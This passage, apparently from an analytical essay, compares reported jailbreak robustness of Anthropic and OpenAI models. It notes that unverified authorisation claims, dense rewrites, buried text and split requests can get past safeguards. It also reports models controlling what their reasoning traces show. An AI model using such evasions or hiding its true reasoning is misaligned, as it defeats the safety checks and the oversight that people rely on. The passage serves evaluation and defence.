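Anthropic's most detailed recent results are for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved both results.

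Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. That may matter more in practice than any elaborate disguise, because a simple claim of permission worked for most of the hackers whose logs Talos studied.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which has extra protections. The contrast suggests that filters account for much of the public model's safety. Anthropic also relied on a filter when a jailbreak of the earlier Fable 5 led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

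OpenAI reports clearer progress in the model itself. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. It says these gains extend to serious cases where the harm comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

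This is the closest either company comes to reporting a remedy for failures to judge inferred harm. But "context" could mean a user's plans becoming clear over a conversation or fragments hidden in a 64,000-token document, and OpenAI's statement doesn't give a rate or a length. Anthropic's summary divides its results by the number of turns and the type of misuse, so neither account shows how the models would respond to dense rewrites or scattered requests. Outside tests give some idea of how Google's models respond, though not its newest. Gemini 3 Pro fulfilled most of the inferred requests in Fu and colleagues' tests.

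Both companies also found that their models had become good at controlling what appears in their own reasoning. This makes it harder to check training methods such as deliberative alignment by reading reasoning traces, because a trace that cites the right rule may not show what determined the answer. It is safer to test the model's behaviour. A developer could write each harmful request in four ways (stated plainly, rewritten in dense prose, buried in long text and split into pieces) and publish the refusal rate for each. Testing harmless requests in the same four forms would show how much of any improvement was over-refusal.
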